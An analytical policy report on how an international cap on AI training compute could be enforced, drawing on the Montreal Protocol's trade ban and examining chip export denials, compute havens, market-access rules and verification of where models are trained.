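The German company Taifun imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons from China over three years, with papers describing them as a legal substitute. It told buyers that they were recycled from German military stocks. A Belgian customer became suspicious of the Chinese markings on the cylinders and had the contents tested, and they proved too pure to be recycled. CFC-12 cost $2 per kilogram in China and sold for $35 in the EU. If Taifun earned that margin on all its CFCs, it made:

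650,000 kg × ($35 − $2) = about $21 million

A court gave Taifun's director a suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000, about 1% of that sum.

American enforcement was tougher. From 1998 to mid-2003, US courts convicted 119 people, who received a total of 76 years in prison and $40 million in fines. The authorities seized 900 tonnes of CFCs, at most 12% of what they thought had entered in 1994 and 1995 alone.

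In 1997 the parties agreed to license their imports and exports of the chemicals. They rejected a proposal to ban trade with any party that failed to set up a licensing system. Licensing gave governments records to compare, but did not end the smuggling. Nepal declared imports of 420 tonnes of CFCs between early 1999 and mid-2000, although it used only about 50 tonnes a year. Traders carried much of the rest over the border into India, sometimes by handcart.

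### CFC-11 from eastern China

China had agreed to close its CFC plants by 2007, and by 2010 the protocol banned production in developing countries too, with narrow exemptions. Yet global emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, rose after 2012. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman attribute the increase to China, citing work by Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019).

Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, along with wind models, to work out where the gas came from. They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. That increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise and came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The amount produced was probably much larger, since foam holds most of the gas for years.

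This violation happened even though China was a party to the protocol. The trade ban could not be used to punish it, because the ban covers only trade with non-parties and much of the gas went into foam used in China. Scientists discovered the violation only because CFC-11 escapes into the air, which anyone can sample. After the findings became public, China increased enforcement, and by 2019 emissions from the region had returned to roughly their earlier level. The parties have been discussing how to deal better with illegal production and trade since 2020, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025).

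The treaty also has ways to put pressure on members. When Russia threatened not to comply in the 1990s, the other parties hinted that they would restrict trade with it, and Barrett believes the hint worked. Russia also received international aid to close its plants. But pressure on a member requires other governments to know about the violation and agree to act, whereas the ban on non-parties applies automatically.

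### The same ban for HFCs from 2033

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs. According to Rabe (2026), developed countries are to cut production and use by 85% by the mid-2030s, with developing countries following into the 2040s. More than 160 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties have ratified the amendment.

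The Kigali Amendment adds HFCs to the import and export bans in Article 4. The amendment has been in force since 2019, but the HFC bans start on January 1, 2033. Countries that have not ratified the amendment by then will count as non-parties for HFCs, even if they belong to the Montreal Protocol.

For HFCs, the new version keeps the old rules on the chemicals, technology and subsidies, but not those on products. A company in a non-party could therefore fill air conditioners with locally made HFCs and export them to parties without breaching Article 4. Countries that import their HFCs will have more reason to join before 2033 than countries that can make their own.

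### Conditions for a ban of this kind

The experience with CFCs suggests seven questions to ask about any other good:

1. Do the parties control most of the supply, or buy most of what outsiders make with it? If not, outsiders lose little by trading among themselves.
2. How long would a non-party need to build its own supply, and at what cost? The ban loses force as that time shortens.
3. Can a customs officer identify the good, or a product containing it, at a reasonable cost?
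4. Would the parties be worse off if they kept trading with outsiders? If the ban mainly hurts their own exporters, outsiders may expect them to drop it.
5. Can users manage without the good, and can its main producers profit from the change?
6. Does the agreement offer reluctant countries enough money or time to make joining tolerable?
7. Can the parties distinguish legal from illegal trade among themselves, and detect secret production on their own territory?

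The first six conditions mostly held for CFCs, except that the second did not hold for a few large countries. The seventh did not hold, and the treaty's worst failures were among its members. Because so many conditions held at once, the case cannot show how many a trade ban needs. Barrett calls the starting conditions for protecting the ozone layer "unusually favourable" and doubts that trade restrictions would work as well for climate change, where almost every product involves some emissions.

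## Denying chips and cloud access to non-parties

A ban on trade with non-parties, like the Montreal Protocol's, would suit AI chips better than most goods because few factories can make them. Scher and colleagues rely on such a ban in their November 2025 draft agreement, which would let parties buy AI chips from one another under supervision but would normally bar sales to other countries. How much this would hurt a compute haven depends on how many chips it already has and on whether a chipmaking country also stays outside the agreement.

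### The draft's rules on non-parties

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body would track chips and coordinate inspections, and either Council member could veto its decisions.

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| I | Only parties may own or run AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them |
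| VI | Parties refuse to sell AI chips, or machines for making them, to non-parties unless there is a special reason to allow it |
| VI | Parties sell other advanced chips, and the machines for making those, to non-parties only if the Technical Body approves and tracks the sale |
| VIII | Parties do not fund, host, teach or equip prohibited AI research |
| X | Parties may look for dangerous AI work in non-parties, but have no duty to |
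| XII | Parties may act against any state that is developing superintelligence or about to, whether or not it has joined |
| XV | A state that leaves must first hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines |

The rule on other advanced chips covers any chip made with 28-nanometer technology or better, which includes the processors in most phones and laptops. The definition does not mention products that contain such chips, so a non-party might still be able to import the phones.

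The research rule would also apply to people who move abroad. In reply to the objection that countries outside the agreement could carry on, MIRI argues that researchers who move to a non-party to do forbidden work should know they risk arrest.

Even among parties, the draft treats chipmaking machines more strictly than chips. The Technical Body would normally approve a sale of chips from one party to another. A sale of machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, which would consider whether the buyer might divert the machines or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep making them for many years. They worry that a country could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw.

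An invented example shows how large the difference is. Suppose a quarter of a country's chips fail each year. If it imports 100,000 chips once, it has about 24,000 left after five years. If it has a factory that makes 100,000 a year, its stock grows toward the point where failures equal production:

100,000 ÷ 0.25 = 400,000 chips

The Montreal Protocol had this the other way around, since it banned sales of CFCs to non-parties but only discouraged sales of CFC factories.

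Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would be very unlikely to accept it as a party. Without an exception, Article VI would then stop the Dutch company ASML from selling chipmaking machines to Taiwan's factories. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

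### Renting chips in a member country

The articles of the draft by Scher and colleagues do not restrict cloud access for non-parties, although Koopmanschap and Barten list it as the only one of the eight proposals they compared that does. The draft's notes say that customers in non-parties could rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would check that nobody used them for forbidden training. The notes mention a ban on renting, or on using AI models over the internet, only as a step the parties could take later.

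Monitored renting has a practical advantage over a ban, because cloud companies enforcing a ban would have to find out who is behind each account, which has proved difficult under US export controls. If inspectors monitor the work itself, they don't need to know who ordered a run to tell whether it is forbidden. Renting also gives a hospital or a bank in a non-party a lawful alternative to smuggled chips.

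Letting non-parties rent the members' computing clusters gives them less reason to join, because MIRI's draft agreement offers access to those clusters as one of the rewards of membership. The parties could charge non-parties more or serve them last, but the draft sets no such terms.

### Buyer quotas and a bill in the US Senate

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes export controls that sort buyers by how far governments trust them. An international council would decide which chips to control and how to classify buyers. National agencies would then license each sale and limit how many chips a buyer could have. Under this system, a trusted university in a non-party state might get chips that the proposal by Scher and colleagues would deny it.

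Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose that cloud companies verify the identity and plans of large customers. They suggest that the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan help decide which chips their registry of chip production should cover. That list leaves out China, which is best placed to supply any buyer the others turn away.

Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States until Congress passes certain laws. Section 4 would require the commerce secretary to prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment to any country without similar laws if the buyer would use them in an AI data center or to train or run AI at scale.

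The bill's test for whether a country has similar laws has little to do with a compute cap. The laws must require government approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and protect communities near data centers, partly by creating union jobs there. A country that capped training runs at 10^24 FLOP might still fail the test. Hardly any country could pass on the day the bill took effect, so it would cut off almost every foreign buyer.

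| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who cannot buy AI chips | Non-parties, with rare exceptions | Buyers who fail the checks or exceed their quota | Large AI users in countries without comparable laws |
| Chipmaking machines | Refused to non-parties | Registered and tracked, with penalties for diversion | No specific rule |
| Cloud access | Open to outsiders under monitoring | Identity checks on large customers | No rule |

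The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee, and its prospects looked poor. Most lawmakers in both parties have rejected a moratorium, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. Democratic Senator John Fetterman said he refused to help hand the lead in AI to China.

### AI chips measured against the CFC ban

The table applies the seven questions from the CFC case to AI chips.

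| Question | Answer for AI chips |
|---|---|
| Do the parties control most of the supply? | Yes, if the main chipmaking countries all take part |
| Would a non-party need long to build its own? | Yes, except China |
| Can customs officers identify the good? | Mostly, with technical help |
| Would the parties be worse off if they kept selling? | Yes, if they believe that a forbidden run endangers them |
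| Can users manage without it, and can producers profit from the change? | No |
| Does the agreement offer reluctant countries enough money or time? | It offers help and access, but no stated sums |
| Can the parties spot illegal trade and secret production? | Secret production, probably; smuggling, less reliably |

The ban's greatest strength is that the chips have few suppliers, fewer than CFCs ever had. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Most AI chips use versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants support. The chips also depend on one company for lithography machines and three for advanced memory.

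Customs officers would find an AI chip harder to recognize than a cylinder of gas, because its function is not obvious from the outside. An expert could identify today's AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. Later designs might look different, and Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition to an annex.

The ban's weakest point is that it conflicts with chip producers' interests. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, but Nvidia has no harmless substitute to offer a customer who wants to train a large model. The draft would also let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Chip companies would therefore lose sales to parties as well as non-parties, and would probably lobby against both rules.

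Governments would keep to a ban on supplying non-parties only if they feared what a non-party might train. Under the Montreal Protocol, continued trade with non-parties would plainly have undone the parties' own cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The harm from a forbidden model is less certain, and the US government has already licensed some advanced chips for sale to China, its main rival.

### Chips from outside the agreement

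China is the only country that could soon supply chips to a haven if it stayed out of the agreement. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) describes Huawei and Cambricon as set to dominate China's sales of AI server chips. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* that analysts expect Chinese chips to reach that share.

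Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, even though Huawei has a large share of one market. Memory is the main obstacle to raising that output. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei ships its own without naming the source. Huawei has brought its next training chip forward by nine months but admits it cannot meet demand, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

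Even a share this small could matter to a compute haven. If Nvidia sold 5 million H100-equivalents in a year (a round figure for illustration), 4% of that would be 200,000, enough for two clusters that could each break the loosest proposed cap. Chinese customers would compete for the same chips, but Huawei is already exploring markets abroad, including Malaysia and Egypt, according to the Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

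China's experience partly supports the warning that denying countries chips encourages them to build a separate supply chain. Four years of US controls have helped turn Chinese buyers toward Chinese chips, but China still does not produce advanced memory in volume. MIRI replies that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, no outside country could make state-of-the-art AI hardware. This is convincing for the next several years, but only if China joins. The draft gives China half the votes on the Council partly on the view that no agreement can work without it.

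Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, a secret chip factory would no longer have to match TSMC's technology. They add that such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied.

South Korea would be the most problematic non-party after China. It is home to two of the three makers of advanced memory, and one of them, Samsung, also runs factories for advanced logic chips. The parties could refuse to sell it new chipmaking machines and spare parts, but the machines already there would keep working for some time. The parties also need Korean memory for their own chips. The draft forbids sales to non-parties but not purchases from them, so South Korea could stay out of the agreement without losing its customers in member countries.

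### How fast a haven's chips would wear out

The ban does not affect chips that a haven already has. If 72% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips are in the United States and Chinese customers own 1.1 million, very roughly 4.5 million are in other countries, some of which might never join the agreement. Governments would also see the ban coming and could stockpile chips during negotiations.

MIRI expects the stock outside the agreement to shrink as chips break down and become obsolete. Breakdowns can be estimated with a simple formula, in which d is the share of chips that fail each year:

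chips left after t years = starting number × (1 − d)^t

The table shows a haven that starts with 100,000 H100-equivalents and gets no more, under two assumed failure rates. The 9% rate is the share of chips Meta's Llama 3 cluster would have lost if every chip or memory fault had destroyed a chip. The 25% rate is a deliberately harsh guess for a site without spare parts or outside engineers. The last column shows how many chips the haven would have needed at the start to do the same work as its remaining chips, assuming that better software reduces the compute needed for a given model by a factor of 1.5 each year, which is Rahman's estimate of progress under an agreement.

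| Years without supply | Chips left at 9% a year | Chips left at 25% a year | Starting chips with the same effect, at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 91,000 | 75,000 | 113,000 |
| 2 | 83,000 | 56,000 | 127,000 |
| 3 | 75,000 | 42,000 | 142,000 |
| 5 | 62,000 | 24,000 | 180,000 |
| 10 | 39,000 | 5,600 | 325,000 |

Even if the haven loses a quarter of its chips each year, it will have enough for almost 13 years to train a 10^25 FLOP model in three months. At the lower loss rate, it will have enough for 39 years. If the haven immediately starts a 10^27 FLOP training run, with the chips working at half their rated speed, losing a quarter of them a year lengthens the run from about 230 days to 255.

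In the last column the haven's position improves although most of its chips fail. Its stock becomes less useful only if software improves more slowly than chips disappear, which at a 25% failure rate means by less than a third each year:

0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.33

The draft's limits on AI research therefore matter to the chip ban too. Software might improve more slowly in a country cut off from new research, so the last column probably favors the haven too much. MIRI thinks a rogue state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the members' advantage.

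Waiting for a haven's chips to become obsolete would not help much either. Companies usually replace AI chips after a few years because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but a haven with no access to newer chips would keep running its old ones. The draft also restricts research into better chips, so the members' hardware would improve more slowly and the haven's would fall behind less.

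A small leak of chips would be enough to maintain the haven's stock. To stay at 100,000 chips, the haven would have to replace 9,000 a year at the lower failure rate and 25,000 at the higher one. Even 25,000 chips is an eighth of the illustrative figure of 200,000 for Huawei's output.

Locks on the chips themselves could make a cutoff take effect much faster. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which a chip performs a fixed number of operations and then stops or slows down until its owner gets a new license. The licensing authority could refuse to renew the license if someone moved the chip to a prohibited country. A haven's chips might then become useless within months. A firmware update could add offline licensing to existing chips within about a year, but owners could refuse to install it, and a skilled government could probably tamper with it. Locks built into the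 hardware would be stronger but could be added only to chips not yet made.

### What a country gains by joining

For a country that wants data centers, the main benefit of joining the agreement is that parties may own AI chips and run existing models on them, as long as inspectors can supervise the work. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could keep its planned campus in Abu Dhabi and continue serving foreign customers there, but nobody could use it to train a model above the limit.

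MIRI also proposes technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members. It expects the United States and China to pay for much of the early monitoring, when few countries would be taking part. Under the draft, members of the Executive Council fund the regular budget, so a small country would pay nothing toward it. But each party would still have to find its large clusters and move them into declared facilities within 120 days, and neither MIRI nor the draft specifies how much aid would be available. China and India agreed to join the Montreal Protocol only when rich countries offered money.

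A country with few AI chips and no plans to train large models gives up little by joining. It might still object to the agreement's decision-making rules. Only the Council can amend the text, and other parties can only recommend changes. If the United States and China later tightened the limits, a poorer member could either accept them or leave and lose its clusters. For reluctant countries that already have many chips, MIRI recommends economic inducements first, followed by trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans.

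Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by saying it reflects who leads in AI, and they would let the Council admit more members. They also argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, including people in countries with no AI industry. If the danger is real, that is a good reason to apply the limits everywhere, but it does not explain why most of the world should have no vote on where the limits are set. Giving a few Council seats to countries without large AI industries would partly answer this objection, although each new member would also gain a veto.

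### Action against a state that persists

If a state goes ahead anyway, under the draft's Article XII the parties start with trade restrictions or sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these measures fail, the parties may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. Scher and colleagues call such "Protective Actions" a last resort. The acting state must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not use the operation to annex territory or change a government.

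The parties might rarely try the milder measures first, because they may skip them in an emergency and a large cluster would create one within hours. Scher and colleagues calculate that even 1,000 H100s using fast 8-bit arithmetic would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. Sanctions take months to have an effect, so they would have to begin while a site was under construction.

The limit is also a low threshold for threatening military force. The draft treats any unauthorized AI development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company in a non-party could exceed them by training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can already download. The requirement that any action be necessary and proportionate should rule out bombing such a project, but each government would judge that for itself before acting.

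The safeguards are weaker against the two most powerful members. The Executive Council reviews each action afterward, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The parties promise not to retaliate against one another for a proper Protective Action, but a target that never joined has made no such promise. Scher and colleagues justify these actions as self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one.

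Scher and colleagues answer that states already take such action when they feel threatened enough, whatever a treaty contains. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, discovered in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In their view, writing the threat down makes it more credible and lets the agreement limit it. The point about deterrence is fair, but a written right to strike could also give a government cover for an attack it wanted for other reasons.

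North Korea is the least encouraging precedent. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions from most of the world, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, also have nuclear weapons. North Korea could produce plutonium in its own reactor, but a haven that China refused to supply could not make its own AI chips, so the parties would have more leverage over it if it had not yet bought them. A haven with 100,000 chips already installed could finish its training run long before it needed replacements.

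## Barring models trained outside the agreement

A developer that completed a forbidden training run in a haven would still need customers, and most of those who can pay for AI are in countries that a serious agreement would have to include. The parties could bar the model with a market-access rule, which sets a condition that a product must meet before anyone can sell it in a territory, wherever it comes from. Countries in the shipping treaties already apply the treaty standards to visiting ships from countries outside them.

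### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, work out the idea in most detail. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, not companies or models:

1. The IAIO sets minimum standards together with national regulators and AI companies.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator licenses and monitors its developers.
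3. The IAIO checks whether the country has adequate laws and enforces them, and then grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods if AI from an uncertified country went into them at any point in the supply chain. They can also stop exporting AI chips to uncertified countries.

The proposal covers only civilian AI and is a licensing system, not a cap. Trager and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring a license for any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and for any data center with more than 1,000 AI chips. Regulators could turn this into a cap by refusing every license above a second, higher threshold.

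Certifying countries rather than companies protects trade secrets. International inspectors who examined the leading developers closely enough to judge their safety would learn how they build their models, and the companies' governments would probably not allow that. Under the proposal, the IAIO judges the national regulator, which is the only body that sees the secrets. A small country with no regulator of its own could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies. This arrangement has a weakness as a way to enforce a cap, because a government that wanted a forbidden model could tell its regulator to overlook the training run.

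Civil aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines but leaves penalties to governments. If a country falls short of the standards, the US aviation regulator can bar its airlines from the United States. The Financial Action Task Force similarly publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They add that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell. The figures are therefore better evidence that countries will change their laws to get off a list than that those laws reduce money laundering.

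A country would join to keep selling AI products to certified countries and buying chips from them. The IAIO could also make enforcing the import and export bans a condition of certification. Governments usually prefer to leave punishing an offender to others, but under this rule a country that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate. The system could still unravel if a country with a very large market left, because others might follow rather than lose access to that market. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests starting with just a few major players.

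In their 2023 report, Trager and colleagues asked governments to use a global summit to set up the system and to agree on its structure within six months. Governments have held several AI summits since, beginning in Britain that November, but they have not created an IAIO. Later proposals for strict limits, such as the draft by Scher and colleagues, rely more on denying chips to countries outside the agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers a treaty body modeled on nuclear or chemical weapons agreements, with its own right of inspection. Trager and colleagues wanted to avoid that arrangement.

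Parts of the idea exist in a milder form. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI policies, scores countries partly on whether they recognize one another's certification bodies and whether they have market-access arrangements for foreign AI services. Such arrangements could one day include a compute cap, but this does not mean that any government plans one.

### European rules on how foreign products are made

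The European Union already regulates AI models from other countries. Under Article 2(1) of its AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, the law applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also applies to companies abroad that provide or use an AI system if the system's output is used in the EU. Developers must document how much compute they used for training. The Act imposes extra duties for large models but does not ban them. If European lawmakers added a ban, Article 2(1) as written would extend it to a model trained in Abu Dhabi.

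Recital 106 of the Act goes further by covering conduct during training. Under the recital, developers who sell a model in the EU should have a policy for respecting EU copyright, including authors' right to opt out of AI training. This holds "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying for training takes place. The purpose is to stop developers from gaining an advantage by training in countries with laxer copyright law. A market rule for compute would likewise stop them from gaining one by training in a haven.

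Nobody yet knows how far this duty reaches. A recital explains a law but does not itself create obligations, and copyright normally applies only within the country that grants it. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) calls the reach of these provisions one of the most prominent issues in the field. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reported that the drafters of the EU's voluntary code for AI developers had removed their references to Recital 106. It expected the EU's Court of Justice to settle related questions eventually. The recital also extends only the duty to have a copyright policy. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that it does not explicitly extend the separate duty to publish a summary of the training data. Parties to a compute cap should put any condition about foreign training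 in the binding text.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left these provisions unchanged. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes other paragraphs of Article 2 but not the first, and it does not alter the duties of general-purpose model developers in Articles 51 to 55 or mention copyright in its recitals. In practice, it mainly postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, partly because the technical standards were not ready. A certification system that opened before its standards existed would have the same problem.

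One of the amendments would be useful for a market rule. The EU's AI Office now supervises an AI system if the company that made it, or another in its corporate group, also made the underlying model. A developer cannot avoid this supervision by having one subsidiary build the model and another sell the product. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists the office's powers over such systems, including the power to demand information, inspect sites and impose fines.

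The EU's carbon border charge is the nearest existing example of a market rule based on how a foreign good was made. Since January 2026 it has applied to imports of steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. Leaving aside the years of gradual introduction, the charge is:

charge = emissions from making the good × EU carbon price − carbon price already paid abroad

Suppose, with invented figures, that making a tonne of steel releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the EU carbon price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the steelmaker has already paid €30 in carbon charges at home for that steel. The importer owes 2 × €80 − €30 = €130.

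Inspecting a steel beam does not reveal how much coal was used to make it, so the EU puts the burden of proof on the seller. A foreign steelmaker can invite an accredited verifier to confirm its emissions, and an importer without verified figures generally pays a carbon charge based on a default value that includes a mark-up. This gives clean producers a reason to open their plants to verifiers, although the EU has no authority over them. Parties to a compute cap could likewise treat any model without accepted proof of its training as forbidden. They would have to ban such models rather than charge for them, because a charge would leave a dangerous model on sale to anyone willing to pay.

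### Proving where a developer trained a model

A finished model's file does not reliably show which chips trained it, in which country, or with how many operations, and anyone can change a label attached to it, so the developer must supply other evidence. Scher and Thiergart describe the general approach to verification, in which a developer makes a claim about its work and gives inspectors enough access to check it.

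One kind of evidence is a training record, which the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 as a way to check limits on large runs. The developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals, together with the code and the data for each interval. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and see whether they get the same weights. If a share f of the intervals is false and inspectors repeat m of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

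1 − (1 − f)^m

Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals, of which 5% are false. Repeating 60 of them, chosen at random, gives a 95% chance of finding a false one and takes about 6% of the original run's compute. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the check would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

Repeating the work exactly is hard because computers round numbers as they add them, so two chips that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different results. A cheat could blame rounding for differences that cheating caused. In 2025 Arasu Arun and colleagues at the company Gensyn published software that fixes the order of operations, so that different types of chip can produce identical results. Another approach is a cryptographic proof, which would let inspectors confirm the work without seeing the data or the weights, but it is still far too slow. A system called Kaizen, published in 2024, needed about 15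 minutes to prove one training step of a model with 10 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model.

Even a perfect record shows how the developer could have produced the model, but not where. Proving the location would require registered chips to sign the saved copies with the same secret keys that can prove where a chip is. Most chips in use lack this feature, so even honest developers could not produce this evidence for their existing models. The parties would need a transition period in which they accepted weaker proof, such as power bills and data center logs.

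Inspectors can also test whether one model was derived from another. This matters if a developer trains a forbidden model in a haven, alters it slightly and presents it at home as its own lawful work. In 2025, Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford University published tests that compare two models' weights to see whether their training began from the same random starting point. The tests correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs drawn from 21 downloadable models, even after long further training. One version also detected parts of a larger model inside a smaller one.

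If the seller will not hand over the weights, inspectors have to rely on the model's answers. In 2025, Ivica Nikolić and colleagues tested whether answers can show that one model descends from another, using more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their method detected 80% to 90% of the models that descended from another, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were correctly identified. That is good enough to choose which developers to investigate, but too unreliable to justify banning a product worth billions of dollars. It is also unclear how well the method works on much larger models.

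| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training record, partly repeated | How the developer could have produced this model, and with how many operations | Where the run took place and who made the training data |
| Signed logs from registered chips | Which chips did the work, and so in which country | Any work on chips outside the registry |
| Comparison of weights | That two models share an ancestor | Where the developer trained the ancestor |
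| Comparison of answers | That two models are probably related | The same, with a notable error rate |

Both kinds of descent test compare the suspect model with the original it may derive from, so inspectors cannot use them if the haven's developer has never released that original. A training record requires no such comparison, so the parties would have to require one from every large developer and use descent tests only to check suspicious cases.

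### Distillation, free downloads and internal use

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It offers a way to pass a forbidden model's abilities to a lawful one. In early 2025 a team led by Stanford researchers collected 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model and used them to train an existing downloadable model further. The resulting model, s1, outscored OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The extra training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. At half their rated speed, that is:

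16 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.5 × 1,560 seconds = about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

This is about a hundred-thousandth of the strictest proposed limit. The example makes distillation look somewhat more effective than it is, because the downloadable model was already capable and the gain was in a narrow field.

A developer could train a large model in a haven, have it write millions of answers, and use them to train a smaller model in a member country. The smaller model's training record would be genuine and under the limit. Zhu's weight comparison would find no relation between the two models if the smaller one was trained from its own initial weights, because the test is designed to ignore the content of the training data. The parties could require developers to declare any AI-written training data and count the compute of the model that wrote it. But AI-written text is now all over the web, so the rule would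 have to cover only data that a developer knowingly collected from a particular model.

Distillation can also happen without the original developer's consent. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which suggests that inspectors could struggle to trace where a developer's data came from.

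With downloadable models, there may be no seller to penalize. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that no single country can contain a model once people can copy its weights freely. Public tools let people run smaller versions on ordinary computers, outside any cloud company's monitoring. Gomes also warns that a ban without a supervised alternative can push users toward unsupervised channels. In a Gartner survey that Gomes cites, 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that their staff used prohibited AI tools.

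A market rule could still keep a forbidden model out of hospitals, banks and large cloud services, which have auditors and a lot to lose. It would also make the model less profitable, although a developer that gives its weights away would have earned little from selling them anyway. The rule would therefore put the least pressure on a government or rich backer that wants to spread a model for reasons other than profit. Gomes's warning applies less strongly to a cap than to a general ban on downloadable models, because people in member countries could still download any model below the limit.

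A developer that uses a forbidden model only inside its own company escapes the market rule. It might have the model trade shares, design drugs or do research for the next model, and sell only the results. Trager and colleagues' import ban would in principle cover a drug designed this way, since AI from an uncertified country is part of its supply chain. But customs officers could no more detect the AI's role than they could tell that a circuit board had been cleaned with CFCs. Internal use also matters most for the danger a cap is meant to prevent, because a model can cause harm or help build a stronger one before anybody offers it for sale.

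### How much pressure a closed market exerts

The effect on a commercial developer depends on how much of its revenue comes from member countries and on what exactly they bar. Take the invented developer from the start, for whom moving abroad costs $1 billion and a forbidden model would earn $5 billion more than the largest permitted one. Suppose also that the permitted model would earn $10 billion worldwide, so the forbidden one would earn $15 billion. If s is the members' share of revenue, the developer's earnings in billions of dollars are:

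- 10 if it stays and obeys the cap
- 10s + 15(1 − s) − 1 if it moves and the members bar only the forbidden model, so that it sells them the permitted one
- 15(1 − s) − 1 if it moves and the members bar everything the company sells

| Members' share of revenue | Stays | Moves, members bar the model | Moves, members bar the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 billion | $14 billion | $14 billion |
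| 25% | $10 billion | $12.8 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion | $11.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 67% | $10 billion | $10.7 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 90% | $10 billion | $9.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

Moving becomes unprofitable once members account for about 27% of the company's revenue if they bar the whole company, or 80% if they bar only the model. The calculation leaves out the cost of training two models, which would make moving slightly less attractive when only the model is barred.

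Developers rarely publish AI revenue by country, so the real share can only be estimated roughly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how such an agreement might end, assumes that the NATO countries and China sign and that weaker states may stay outside. Those signatories produce roughly two-thirds of world economic output, and the NATO countries alone produce about half. Spending on AI is probably more concentrated in rich countries than output is. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about 49% of its 2024 revenue in the United States and another 29% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, though most of that revenue came from advertising.

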